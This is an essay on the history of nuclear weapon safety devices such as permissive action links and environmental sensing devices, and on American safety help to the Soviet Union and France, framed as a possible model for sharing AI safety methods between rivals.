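# Nuclear Safety Cooperation Between Rival States and Its Lessons for Sharing AI Safety Methods

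## Nuclear weapon safety and the arguments over helping a rival with it

In nuclear safety cooperation between rival states, one nuclear power helps another that it opposes or does not fully trust to keep its weapons, weapon materials or reactors from causing a disaster. The United States has given much of this help. American officials started telling the Soviet Union about the locks on American weapons in the 1960s, and in later decades they faced similar choices with France, China, Russia and Pakistan. They gave a great deal of help in some cases, only a few hints in others, and sometimes nothing. More recently, people worried about advanced AI have asked whether this record offers a model for sharing AI safety methods with rivals.

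Helping a rival make its nuclear weapons safer has always been contentious, because the rival may be able to deploy a weapon more freely if it is less likely to go off by mistake. How far that is true depends on the safety device, so this section describes the devices first.

### Accident, misuse and theft

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the arming and safety systems of American warheads, divides the subject into safety, security and use control. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) covers the three disciplines from 1949 to 1996. They deal with different dangers, but people arguing about "nuclear safety" often switch from one to another without saying so.

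Nuclear weapon safety means preventing an accidental nuclear detonation, for example in a fire or a fall. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two nuclear bombs separated from it. One fell free and broke apart on the ground. The other caused more concern, although it came down under its parachute with little damage. According to Weaver, a Sandia engineer, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. Only a switch set to "safe" kept the firing signal from the explosives. Parker Jones, who reviewed the case at Sandia in 1969, pointed out that other bombs had flown with the same type of switch in the wrong position because of shorted wires or human error.

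Use control means preventing anyone without authority from detonating or launching a weapon. Around 1960, NATO allies had aircraft loaded with American bombs, with allied pilots in the cockpit, ready to take off at the first warning. American inspectors at a German airfield found that the only US control over one such aircraft was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When they asked what he would do if the pilot took off without orders, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

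Physical security covers the guards, vaults and alarms around weapons. For plutonium and enriched uranium, the term is material protection, control and accounting, which means guarding, tracking and measuring the material so that nobody can take any unnoticed. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months. He took so little at a time that the losses looked like ordinary waste, and police caught him by chance.

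Nuclear safeguards address different risks. A coded lock would not have helped when a bomb fell at Goldsboro, and a switch that checks for a real flight does little to stop a pilot who flies to a target without authorization. Neither device prevents an employee from smuggling out uranium.

### How a sensing device works

Crews carrying early American bombs kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the bomb and inserted it in flight, so that a crash before then could set off only ordinary explosive. This simple safety measure took time that the military, fearing a surprise attack, no longer thought it had. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) explains that it also could not work for missiles, since nobody can insert a capsule into a warhead in flight. In the late 1950s designers moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, which contained the nuclear material from manufacture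 onwards, so switches had to replace physical separation as the safety measure.

The environmental sensing device was one of those switches. Stevens dates its arrival in warheads to 1958. It sits in the arming circuit and holds the circuit open until the weapon has gone through the physical conditions of a real delivery. For a ballistic missile warhead, the steps run roughly as follows:

1. Before launch the switch is open, and the arming signal cannot pass.
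2. At launch an accelerometer registers the long, steady push of the rocket motor. A warhead that rolls off a truck gets a jolt, which is a different pattern.
3. The motor burns out and the warhead coasts in free fall.
4. The warhead re-enters the atmosphere and the air slows it.
5. If the expected readings have come in the right order and within set limits, the switch closes and arming can continue. Otherwise it stays open.

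Sensors for bombs may also measure air pressure. Bombs are harder to make safe, though, because a bomb that drops out of a disintegrating aircraft falls much like one dropped on purpose. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) counts 32 accidents with American weapons between 1950 and 1980, and one of its lessons is that accidents often resemble intentional delivery.

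A worse problem was that engineers had calculated the odds of an accidental detonation from assumptions about damaged parts, such as that soldered joints would melt in a fire and leave a harmless open circuit. After 1968, a new safety group at Sandia tested these assumptions by burning and crushing components. Circuit boards melted and shorted to other places, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact. Weaver recounts that the group filled a room with the charred boards and showed it to Sandia's managers and visitors from the Defense Department. These findings matter for whether to help a rival, because engineers elsewhere who had never run such tests could be relying on the same assumption about solder.

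The design that followed encloses the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier against stray energy. A "strong link", a rugged mechanical switch, controls each path through the barrier and lets energy pass only after receiving a complex pattern of pulses that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Modern weapons have two strong links. One responds to a pattern that a human operator must enter, and the other to a pattern that the weapon's sensors send when they detect the right trajectory. Inside the barrier is a "weak link", a part the weapon needs in order to work, such as a capacitor made of material with a low melting point. In a fire, the weak link fails permanently before the barrier or the strong links do.

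The numerical standard, set in 1968, requires that the probability of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a given accident. No laboratory could test enough copies of a switch to demonstrate a failure probability of one in a million. Laboratories can test for one in a thousand, however, and two independent switches that each meet that level have a one in a million chance of both failing. This calculation holds only if no single cause can defeat both switches, which becomes harder to guarantee as a design grows more complicated. Even in the United States these safety features spread slowly, and by Weaver's account only half the stockpile had them as late as 1990.

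### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock in a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), the original worry was America's allies, although the locks also guard against terrorists, enemy troops and rogue Americans.

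Agnew had described a prototype the year before. A small receiver sits deep inside the weapon, and a cable runs from it to a connector that the crew can reach. While the weapon is locked, an open switch in the receiver breaks the arming circuit. When an authorised order comes down the chain of command, the crew obtains the code and enters it through a plug-in controller. Only a correct code closes the switch. Arming the weapon still requires the crew to send the arming signal and the sensing device to register a real delivery. *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997), from the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a private reference site, adds that a PAL needs two codes at about the same time, so that no one can unlock a weapon alone.

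The categories below follow the Archive's list, which has no Category E.

| Type | Code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | Short number, set by hand | A plain combination lock |
| Category A | One code of 4 digits | An electromechanical switch |
| Category B | 4 digits | Operation from the ground or from the aircraft; later versions limited the number of tries |
| Category C | One code of 6 digits | A longer code, with lockout after too many wrong tries |
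| Category D | Several codes of 6 digits | Separate codes for different groups of weapons |
| Category F | Several codes of 12 digits | A far longer code |

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible combinations, so a thief who could try one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. A twelve-digit code has a trillion, and a limit on wrong guesses would stop him after he had tried only a small fraction of them.

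The main threat was always that someone with tools would wire around the lock rather than guess the code, which was difficult but possible with the early PALs. Designers gave some of them false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. They also buried the lock deeper in the weapon, and later put a protective skin around the lock or the whole weapon, so that cutting through it makes the weapon unusable. Entering too many wrong codes can have the same effect. Bellovin, who worked from unclassified documents and never held a clearance, concluded that nobody appears able to bypass a Category F lock. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) makes the more modest claim that such locks delay a deliberate unauthorised detonation, while guards and procedures provide the rest of the protection.

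These changes also made PALs harder to share. An engineer could describe a Category A switch to a foreigner as a box with a cable, but a Category F lock is part of the weapon, so advice on fitting a similar lock quickly leads to questions about the weapon's design. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding later included this difficulty in a theory of when such transfers succeed.

Even the United States, which had the technology, did not apply it consistently to its own weapons. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PALs in 1974, and in 1981 half the locks in service were mechanical combination locks. Bellovin repeats the well-known story that the launch code on American strategic missiles was eight zeros, which the Air Force has denied.

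### The weapons laboratories

Most of the people who understand these devices work in weapons laboratories, which design warheads, model and test how they behave, and examine ageing ones for faults. The United States has three. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosive. Sandia National Laboratories, also in New Mexico, designs the parts that keep energy away from the explosive and prevent unauthorised access to the weapon, and it is responsible for the safety of the whole system.

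Russia's two main design laboratories are VNIIEF at Sarov, known in Soviet times as Arzamas-16, and VNIITF at Snezhinsk, formerly Chelyabinsk-70. VNIIA in Moscow develops arming and firing equipment. China concentrates most of this work in the China Academy of Engineering Physics, headquartered in Mianyang, Sichuan.

The US nuclear weapons laboratories answer to the Department of Energy, not the armed forces. Plummer and Greenwood say the main reason is to put safety on an equal footing with wartime performance. Laboratory engineers had often pressed for safety devices that the military was reluctant to adopt. In the late 1950s, for example, the Army opposed sensing devices on its missile warheads because an extra switch could fail in war. The laboratories' role in safety makes them natural partners for foreign safety engineers, but they also hold the design secrets, so security officials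 worry when laboratory staff meet their foreign counterparts.

### Why help, and why not

The case for helping is that the consequences of a nuclear accident extend beyond the weapon's owner. A missile launched without authority kills as many people as one launched on orders, and the government under attack may be unable to tell the difference before it retaliates. During a crisis, an accidental explosion on a state's own territory could be mistaken for an enemy strike for some hours. On this view, a faulty switch in a rival's weapon endangers everyone, and the easiest way to reduce the danger is to fix the weapon itself.

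Weaver cites a Sandia study and a NATO research workshop, both from the mid-1990s, that favoured discussions among the five recognised nuclear powers on good practice in weapon safety and control. Both recommended informal exchanges and concluded that a formal summit would do more harm than good. Sandia was not neutral, since its own engineers would have taken a large part in the discussions. Both studies also listed risks, which overlap with recurring objections to this kind of cooperation.

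One objection is that safety help could encourage horizontal proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. The danger of accidents and theft is one reason for a state not to build them. If established powers help states that have no bomb yet, or have only just built one, to manage that danger, they weaken this reason and may also appear to accept the new arsenal. The objection applied only weakly to the Soviet Union, which already had a large arsenal, but it applies much more strongly to a state like Pakistan. Peter Feaver and Emerson Niou later modeled the dilemma formally.

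The readiness objection concerns vertical proliferation, the growth or increased readiness of an existing arsenal. A government that fears losing control of its weapons may keep them in storage or disassembled. If it receives good locks, it may decide that it is safe enough to deploy the weapons.

A safety device can raise the total risk if it leads a state to deploy its weapons more often, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state deploys its weapons on 30 days a year, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an unauthorised detonation each day. The risk for the year is about 30 in 100,000. A foreign power then supplies a lock that cuts the daily risk to 1 in 500,000, and the reassured generals deploy the weapons on 300 days. The yearly risk is now 300 in 500,000, or 60 in 100,000. It has doubled, even though each day of deployment is five times safer. The lock would have lowered the yearly risk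 only if the state had deployed the weapons on fewer than 150 days.

The example overstates the lock's benefit in one respect, because a PAL does nothing about fires and crashes, and the chance of those would go up roughly tenfold with the extra days. American experience is consistent with this. The accidents at Goldsboro, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968 all happened while the United States was keeping armed bombers in the air, and it stopped the flights the day after the Thule accident.

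The US military at first resisted permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, partly from resentment and partly from fear that the locks would fail in war. According to Bellovin, the generals came round because locked weapons could be placed nearer the front line without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. This precedent shows that better locks can lead a military to deploy weapons further forward, but it doesn't show how large the effect is, and nobody seems to have measured whether the total risk in Europe went up or down. In any later case, the main question is whether the rival's deployments depend on its confidence in its locks. If a state already deploys its weapons all year round, better locks can't lead it to deploy them on more days, so the locks would mostly improve safety.

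A third worry is that helping a rival exposes the helper's own weapons. Explaining how a warhead fails safely also reveals how to make it fail, and an enemy who knew which conditions disable American warheads might try to create them. Discussion of the lock can also stray into the design of the weapon. The recipient has similar fears. It must reveal something about its own weapons to get useful advice, and it may suspect that a foreign lock contains a hidden way to disable its arsenal. The risk depends on the device. Bellovin notes that the pulse pattern that opens a strong link is unclassified, because it has to be unlike anything an accident could produce, and secrecy does not help with that. A PAL has to stop an intelligent thief, so its code must stay secret, and details of its protective skin would be very useful to the thief.

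Finally, helping a rival is politically risky at home. An official who does so has to defend spending money, or giving up secrets, on weapons that may be aimed at his own voters. He can't point to an accident that the help prevented, but he can be blamed if relations sour or someone alleges that secrets have leaked. This objection has no bearing on whether the help reduces risk, but it can still stop a programme.

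### Two legal limits

Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They also may not in any way assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire such weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Its second duty, which concerns help to non-nuclear-weapon states, therefore does not cover advice on locks to any of those five. Pakistan, which tested in 1998, is still a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, however many warheads it has, and so are India and Israel. Helping such a country with fences and guard training is fairly easy to defend. Supplying a device that goes inside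 the warhead is harder to defend, because one lawyer can argue that a lock plays no part in making a bomb while another replies that it helps turn a bomb into a usable weapon.

The second limit is American law, which applies whoever the recipient is. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, rewritten in 1954, created the category of restricted data for information on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if no one has marked it, and officials may not pass it to another state without special authority. In 1958 Congress allowed sharing with close allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons, and Britain signed a mutual defence agreement on that basis the same year. No such general arrangement existed for rivals. American experts who wanted to help them had to keep to unclassified principles, such as those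 Sandia engineers present at open conferences, provide equipment that reveals nothing about a warhead, or persuade their government to make an exception.

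## Telling the Soviet Union about weapon locks

Between 1961 and 1963, the Kennedy administration let the Soviet Union know that American nuclear weapons were getting coded locks, called permissive action links (PALs), and roughly how the locks worked. This was the first help the United States gave the Soviet Union with controlling its nuclear weapons. The administration shared no hardware or drawings and asked for nothing in return.

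Telling the Soviet Union about weapon locks without asking for anything in return was a departure from an earlier American proposal. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had suggested to President Truman that Washington share what it knew about the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb if Moscow stopped trying to build one. The two countries never made this bargain, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Frketic, Harrison and colleagues (1996), in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age*, still count Stimson's idea as the start of American nuclear help to the Soviet Union. They were four American officers on a fellowship at Harvard, looking for precedents for helping new nuclear states, so they had some reason to favor a long list.

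### From a magazine to Dubrovnik

The Soviet embassy could read about the idea of the lock in 1961 in the Saturday Evening Post, a mass-market American magazine. Sandia showed Congress a prototype that spring. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962) then committed the government to buying locks for every weapon already sent to NATO commands or due to go there, whether American or allied forces were to use it. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, officials had two dangers in mind, "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

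Six months later, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the administration turned its attention to Soviet weapons. On 19 December 1962 John McNaughton, an assistant to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, described the American lock system in general terms at an international arms control symposium at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. In a 1987 article in the journal *Survival*, the political scientist Dan Caldwell wrote that Kennedy and McNamara had decided to tell the Soviet leadership about the system and used McNaughton's speech to do so.

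The administration also briefed academics before the 1963 Pugwash meeting in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, let scientists from both blocs discuss nuclear weapons without speaking for their governments. Caldwell, relying on reports of the meeting, says American scientists explained the locks to Soviet scientists there with the administration's approval. There was also a contact with Soviet officials in Chicago.

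These were odd channels for telling a rival something the president wanted it to know, but they complied with the law on restricted data because speakers at an open symposium could say only what anyone was allowed to hear. The administration also didn't have to negotiate with Moscow or get a treaty through the Senate. The Soviet government could use the information without admitting that its controls needed work or revealing anything about its own warheads.

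The other side may take a public speech for propaganda or a trick, and the Soviets might have wondered why the Americans would want Soviet missiles to be better run. The scientists probably did more good than the speech, since they could answer questions and some of their listeners had known them for years.

### What the missile crisis changed

Kennedy already feared accidental war. Officials had told him of more than 60 accidents and other incidents with American nuclear weapons, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, reportedly once admitted that his side had to destroy a stray missile in flight over Alaska. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy's fear more specific.

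During the crisis, American strategic forces went to DEFCON 2, one step short of readiness for general war. The Soviet Union also raised its alert level, but by less, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. In Caldwell's account, Kennedy's officials found it curious that Moscow had never ordered a full alert of its missile forces, and thought one reason was that Soviet leaders lacked confidence in their command and control. If they were right, Soviet leaders might have to ready their missiles in the next crisis despite doubting their ability to control them.

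Records that came out after the Cold War show how Moscow kept control of its nuclear weapons in Cuba. Soviet forces stored the warheads away from the missiles. In September, the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, declined to sign a written order that would have let General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander on the island, use nuclear weapons on his own authority in some circumstances. On 22 and 25 October, Malinovsky cabled Pliev not to use any nuclear weapons without explicit permission from Moscow.

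The orders were followed. But this control depends on keeping the weapons unready and on the obedience of whoever has the key to the store. Once crews have fitted the warheads to the missiles, most of the protection is gone. Learning about coded locks was valuable to a government in Moscow's position because they let leaders keep their veto over a weapon that is otherwise ready to fire.

### Why a general idea was enough

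Soviet engineers could use the news that the Americans had decided to put coded switches into weapons meant for war, over the objections of their own military. They did not need a drawing of the switch, because the American lock of 1962 was still a simple device and these engineers had put a man into orbit the year before.

That news is useful inside a defence ministry. Generals in any country will object that a lock may jam when the order comes. An engineer in Moscow who wanted locks could now answer that the United States had considered the same risk and accepted it. Soviet engineers may never have made this argument, but it is one way that a single paragraph of a speech could have had a larger effect than its technical content would suggest.

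The general idea also had limits. A designer could learn from it to put a lock in the circuit, but could learn little about how to keep someone with tools from wiring around it, so the quality of Soviet locks would depend on Soviet engineers. None of the later American work on that problem could have been disclosed in a public speech. The earlier disclosures carried little risk because the lock could still be described without describing the weapon.

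### Would a safer force go on alert more readily?

Some people inside the administration opposed telling Moscow at all. Their argument was the readiness objection, with October as a new example. If Soviet leaders had held back then because they distrusted their own controls, that distrust had helped the United States. A good lock would remove it, and the whole Soviet force might go to full alert in the next crisis.

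Supporters and opponents of the disclosure relied on the same guess about what Soviet leaders had been thinking, and that guess may have been wrong. Moscow had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington in 1962, and visible preparations to launch them could have provoked the American attack that Soviet leaders feared. If that risk held them back, better locks would not have changed their behaviour much in either direction.

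Later events give the objection some support, but in day-to-day readiness rather than in the crisis alert that was feared. The Arms Control Association points out that neither side ever again raised its forces to the alert levels of October 1962. *Break-up of the U.S.S.R* (Blair, 1992) describes the Soviet system as it stood at the end of the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, drew on interviews with former officers of the Soviet rocket forces. He found that separate custodians, who answered to the defence ministry and stood outside the ordinary chain of command, looked after warheads in storage. On armed strategic missiles on combat alert, electronic blocking systems had replaced these custodians.

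The Soviet Union went from storing warheads separately, as in Cuba, to keeping armed missiles on alert all year, with locks replacing separate storage as the guard against unauthorized use. In the autumn of 1991, the two sides each took about five hundred intercontinental missiles off alert. Locks were only part of the cause. Silos and storable fuels made constant readiness possible, and fear of a surprise attack made it attractive. But leaders so anxious about control would probably not have left armed warheads on missiles for years without some substitute for the locked store. The objectors were probably right that locks and readiness go together, though they expected the effect in a crisis and it seems to have come in peacetime.

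It is still unclear whether the risk of unauthorised use rose or fell, because nobody has the numbers to settle it. A missile that is always armed gives a rogue crew more opportunities than one whose warhead is kept elsewhere, but a crew without the code cannot easily use those opportunities.

### Did the Soviet Union adopt locks because of this?

Few dispute that the Soviet Union had locks by the 1980s. In a 1985 book chapter, Stephen Meyer, an American specialist on Soviet forces, inferred that Moscow had put PALs on its shorter-range nuclear weapons and comparable mechanical and electronic locks on its strategic ones. Frketic and colleagues rely on him when they cite Soviet locks as a precedent, but they leave open the most important question, which is whether the American offers influenced the Soviet Union to install them.

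Marshal V. F. Tolubko, who commanded the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, wrote in the mid-1980s that modern Soviet missile systems had automated functions resembling those of a PAL. Frketic and colleagues report that he also acknowledged that the Soviets had received the early American information. This would be stronger evidence if it were reliable, but they date his writings to 1984 and 1986 and cite Meyer's chapter for both. That chapter came out in 1985 and cannot have reported an article from the following year, so the citation contains an error. Until someone checks the Russian text, the safer reading is that Tolubko confirmed only that the devices existed. Even if he did say that the information arrived, that would not show that the Soviets acted on it.

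There is a good case that Moscow would have built locks anyway. Blair traces Soviet nuclear controls to a core value of Russian political culture, collective decision-making with tight control from the centre, and judges them stricter than those of any other nuclear power, including the United States. No single person could order a launch. Except in certain extreme wartime conditions, the president, the defence minister, the chief of the general staff and the commanders of the nuclear forces all had to take part. The rules were stricter at higher levels because a rogue leader could do far more damage than a rogue lieutenant. Lower down, one organisation looked after the warheads and another directed the combat units. Senior headquarters could monitor the units below them and disable their launchers electronically, and the general staff held the codes that unlocked the weapons.

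In a system like that, a coded lock is an obvious next step, since the central leadership had been looking for ways to keep control of the weapons since long before McNaughton's speech. The pattern of Soviet locks also differs from what imitation would suggest. Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons in NATO commands because the Americans were worried about allied access to them, whereas the Soviet Union put blocking devices on its strategic missiles at home, where it had only its own officers to worry about.

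Soviet behaviour in later talks is consistent with this, but also with other explanations. The United States was ready to share more about PALs during the negotiations that led to the 1971 "Accidents Measures" agreement, in which the two governments undertook to guard against accidental and unauthorised launches. Sidney Graybeal, one of the American negotiators, told Caldwell that the Soviet side showed no interest, so the Americans did not share the information. Moscow may already have had locks it liked, or its negotiators may not have wanted, or been allowed, to discuss their weapons with Americans. A government that had built its locks on American advice ten years earlier might have wanted to hear about newer models, but that is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

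The published evidence is enough to rank the explanations for Soviet weapon locks, but not to settle which is correct. The most likely seems to be that the American news sped up work already under way. Independent development seems less likely, and imitation less likely still.

The 1962 decision did not depend on the answer. The administration disclosed only a description of a device that had already appeared in a popular magazine. Even a small chance of getting Soviet locks a year or two earlier justified disclosing so little, unless one gave great weight to the readiness objection. Frketic and colleagues argue that such help has succeeded because no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident or without authority. That argument is weaker, because arsenals that received no American help have the same record.

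### Proposals between 1965 and 1987

Officials and scholars repeatedly raised the idea of a fuller transfer. In 1965 a government committee on nuclear proliferation, chaired by the former deputy defence secretary Roswell Gilpatric, concluded that the United States should consider helping Britain, France and the Soviet Union with safety devices and with something else that a censor deleted from the published text. A committee member told an interviewer that the group had discussed providing PALs to other nuclear states, and Caldwell thought it plausible that the deleted word was PAL. The United States did not go beyond considering such help for Moscow, although Graybeal's delegation had information ready that it never delivered.

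In his 1987 article, Caldwell showed that an American government had once deliberately told its main enemy about the locks, and he argued for sharing the technology with other nuclear powers. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, ranked the article among the best arguments for sharing. But the lock had changed since McNaughton described it, and advice on fitting the newest PALs would have involved restricted data. The older, simpler types were easier to share, but the Soviet Union had its own devices by then and had already passed up one chance to learn more.

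The United States seems never to have tried the proposal with the Soviet Union. Frketic and colleagues' summary of American nuclear help to Moscow goes straight from the disclosures after the missile crisis to the aid of the 1990s. The openness of 1962 also didn't become routine. Lewis recalls that as late as 1999 a friend published an article arguing that the government should declassify basic information about PALs.

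### After the coup of August 1991

In August 1991 a group of senior officials, including the defence minister, tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The minister was one of the people whose consent the Soviet system required for a nuclear launch. According to Blair, the coup attempt compromised and degraded the command system, but the system never lost its ability to prevent unauthorised use. He thought the coup had shown that no lock can stop a launch if enough of the people at the top act together, because they hold the codes between them.

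Western governments now had more to fear, because the Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons spread over perhaps ten of its republics, and the republics were leaving. Locks would slow down anyone who seized a weapon, but Blair warned that if a military unit fell apart and nobody regained control fairly soon, the people holding the weapon could eventually get past the lock.

On 27 September, five weeks after the coup collapsed, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from the field, and invited Moscow to do the same. In that speech he also offered talks on the safe storage, transport and dismantling of warheads, and on how to improve their physical security and safety. His third proposal went well beyond what Kennedy had done: the two governments would discuss their nuclear command and control arrangements and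 how these could better prevent accidental or unauthorised use.

Gorbachev answered on 5 October. He matched the withdrawals and agreed to talk about storing, moving and disposing of warheads, and about nuclear safety in general. He was more reserved about command and control. He announced that he was putting all Soviet strategic weapons under a single operational command, a step he could take without showing the Americans anything.

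The withdrawals moved much faster than the talks. By July 1992 every short-range nuclear weapon had left the republics outside Russia. In Blair's view, the most important effect of the two presidents' announcements was to reduce the danger that someone would seize part of the scattered Soviet arsenal. The two governments took weapons away from the troops, which was in a sense the opposite of the 1962 remedy of locking weapons so that they could safely stay with the troops. Withdrawal also didn't require either government to explain a device to the other. It carried its own risk, because thieves might have got at the thousands of small warheads travelling across a disintegrating country.

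After the Soviet Union broke up, its weapon locks proved useful in Ukraine, which had strategic missiles on its soil and an interest in controlling them. Blair reported in 1992 that President Leonid Kravchuk had apparently gained the ability to cut the communications that would normally carry launch orders from Moscow, at a rocket army headquarters in Vinnytsia. This gave him a crude veto, which Moscow could bypass in an emergency. He could not launch the missiles himself, because the codes were in Russia. Whoever deserves credit for the idea, such locks helped prevent the break-up from creating several nuclear states at once.

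After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia was more forthcoming than Gorbachev had been. In June 1992 Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed a charter under which the two countries planned to discuss warning systems, nuclear safety and security, and other aspects of command and control. Blair expected a joint early warning centre to follow. He also wanted further measures, including the destruction of all weapons without modern PALs, which suggests that some weapons still lacked them. Progress on command and control remained slow. The two governments did not sign an agreement for a joint warning centre until 2000, and the centre never opened. They made more progress on warhead safety, agreeing in 1994 to a formal exchange of technical information, which their weapons laboratories carried out.

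## Secret American help to the French nuclear programme

In 1971, six years after the Gilpatric committee's report, President Richard Nixon approved talks with France on nuclear weapon safety. He also approved secret help with French missiles, and by 1973 his officials were looking for a legal way to advise on French warheads. They settled on negative guidance, which means telling another state's experts whether they are on the right track without giving them the design.

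France was an ally rather than a rival, though it had left NATO's military command in 1966 to control its own defence. But the American law on restricted data applied to French engineers as well as Soviet ones. Officials therefore had to find a way to advise on a foreign weapon without disclosing secrets about American weapons, and American scientists later used the same method with Russians.

Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, made the programme public in "The Covert French Connection", published in Foreign Policy in the summer of 1989. He had interviewed more than 100 former officials and dated its start to 1973. In 2011 William Burr of the National Security Archive published more than fifty declassified documents on the programme with the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. The Archive's announcement, reprinted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over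 fredssagen og international politik 26. maj 2011* (2011), gives an earlier start of 1970–71.

### Why Nixon wanted a better French force

Presidents Kennedy and Johnson had opposed the French force. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, writes in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that they feared the spread of nuclear weapons could drag the United States into a nuclear war. By the time Nixon took office in 1969, France had tested a hydrogen bomb and nobody in Washington could stop the programme. Nixon preferred a French force that worked and added to the threat facing Moscow. Helping would also let the Americans see what the French were building.

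On 27 July 1973, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Robert Galley, the French armed forces minister, that if a major French military programme collapsed, France's alternative would be neutralism, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973). Galley was worried about time and money. He estimated that French technology would reach the 1969 American level in 1982, and that Soviet defences would have improved by then.

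Three weeks later, with no French official in the room, Kissinger called the plan "a totally cynical exercise". He was quarrelling with the European allies that year and thought he could use France to divide them. The plan was to give the French "tidbits" and the impression that more would follow. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day records a warning from John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, who handled the exchanges with France. Foster said that however careful he was, the French later treated his words as an implied commitment.

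Kissinger also said at that meeting that if the French were going to build a deterrent, it ought to be good. He may well have had both motives, but neither had much to do with preventing accidents.

### The law and Congress

The Atomic Energy Act let the president give restricted data to an ally only if he determined that this posed no unreasonable risk and that the ally was making "substantial and material contributions" to the common defence. France's absence from NATO's command made the second finding awkward. Kissinger told Galley that France was in theory as eligible as Britain, but that in practice there would be more resentment. He said most of the American bureaucracy wanted to isolate France and, if possible, penalise it.

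Wider cooperation also raised a military concern. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, Laird asked the president to consider how it would affect the security and vulnerability of America's own weapons. Many of the French questions were about how nuclear explosions disable missiles, and the answers could apply to American missiles too.

Congress knew about part of the programme. In April 1971 word of the offers on missiles and computers leaked to its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In November the committee held a hearing on the planned safety talks, which *Memorandum from Theodore L Eliot Jr. to Henry A. Kissinger* (Eliot, 1971) described for the White House. By August 1973, with the Senate investigating Watergate, Kissinger wanted to limit the new help to what did not require going to Congress. He thought he could criticise French plans and pass on intelligence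 within that limit. Letting France use the American underground test site would go beyond it, so he expected to brief a few members of Congress about that.

The clearest legal reasoning appears in the record of a meeting on 24 September 1973, which Scowcroft (1973) sent to Kissinger in *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, read Galley the relevant passage of the Act. He said that the Americans could probably give negative guidance without raising the legal issue, though it was a delicate matter. He did not explain why, but presumably the argument was that the design under discussion was French, so an American who rejected it was not handing over an American design.

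This argument is weak because an American scientist who knows that an approach will fail usually knows it from American tests and calculations, and the Act covers weapon design information whether it is conveyed by a drawing or a shake of the head. Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy, reported that the Pentagon was concerned about proceeding without a formal presidential determination, and that Schlesinger would not go further without word from Kissinger. The Americans postponed a meeting that the French had requested for 10 October solely to discuss warheads.

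Schlesinger found the limits under the Non-Proliferation Treaty unclear. He worried that some people would disapprove if France tested in the atmosphere after receiving American help. That concern fits the 1963 test ban treaty better, since its members promised not to encourage anyone's atmospheric tests. The United States had signed both treaties, but France had signed neither.

### How negative guidance worked

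Galley raised the idea himself in July 1973, when he asked for guidelines in place of technology. General Vernon Walters, the deputy director of the CIA, described this as showing the French the dead ends, and Schlesinger remarked that the Americans had done a fair amount of it with the British. At a second meeting, at San Clemente in California, Kissinger compared it to a seminar. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation with Robert Galley, August 31, 1973* (1973) and the July record together describe a procedure like this:

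1. French experts work out several possible approaches to a problem on their own.
2. They describe these approaches to a few American experts.
3. The Americans compare them with what they know from their own work, which they do not show.
4. They say which approaches are wrong or needlessly complicated.
5. The French drop those, spend their money on what remains, and may come back with another question.

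In July Galley gave the example of a French team that has "five ways" past a difficulty and consults an American, who says that one of them is wrong. In September he had a real case, which was at the top of the French list of needs. France had three approaches to one part of a warhead and wanted help choosing the right one.

If France were choosing among three approaches, the Americans could identify the right one by saying only that the other two were wrong. If each approach needed its own series of tests, France could then skip two of them. The National Security Archive likens the method to the game of twenty questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million, so a questioner can learn a great deal from someone who volunteers nothing.

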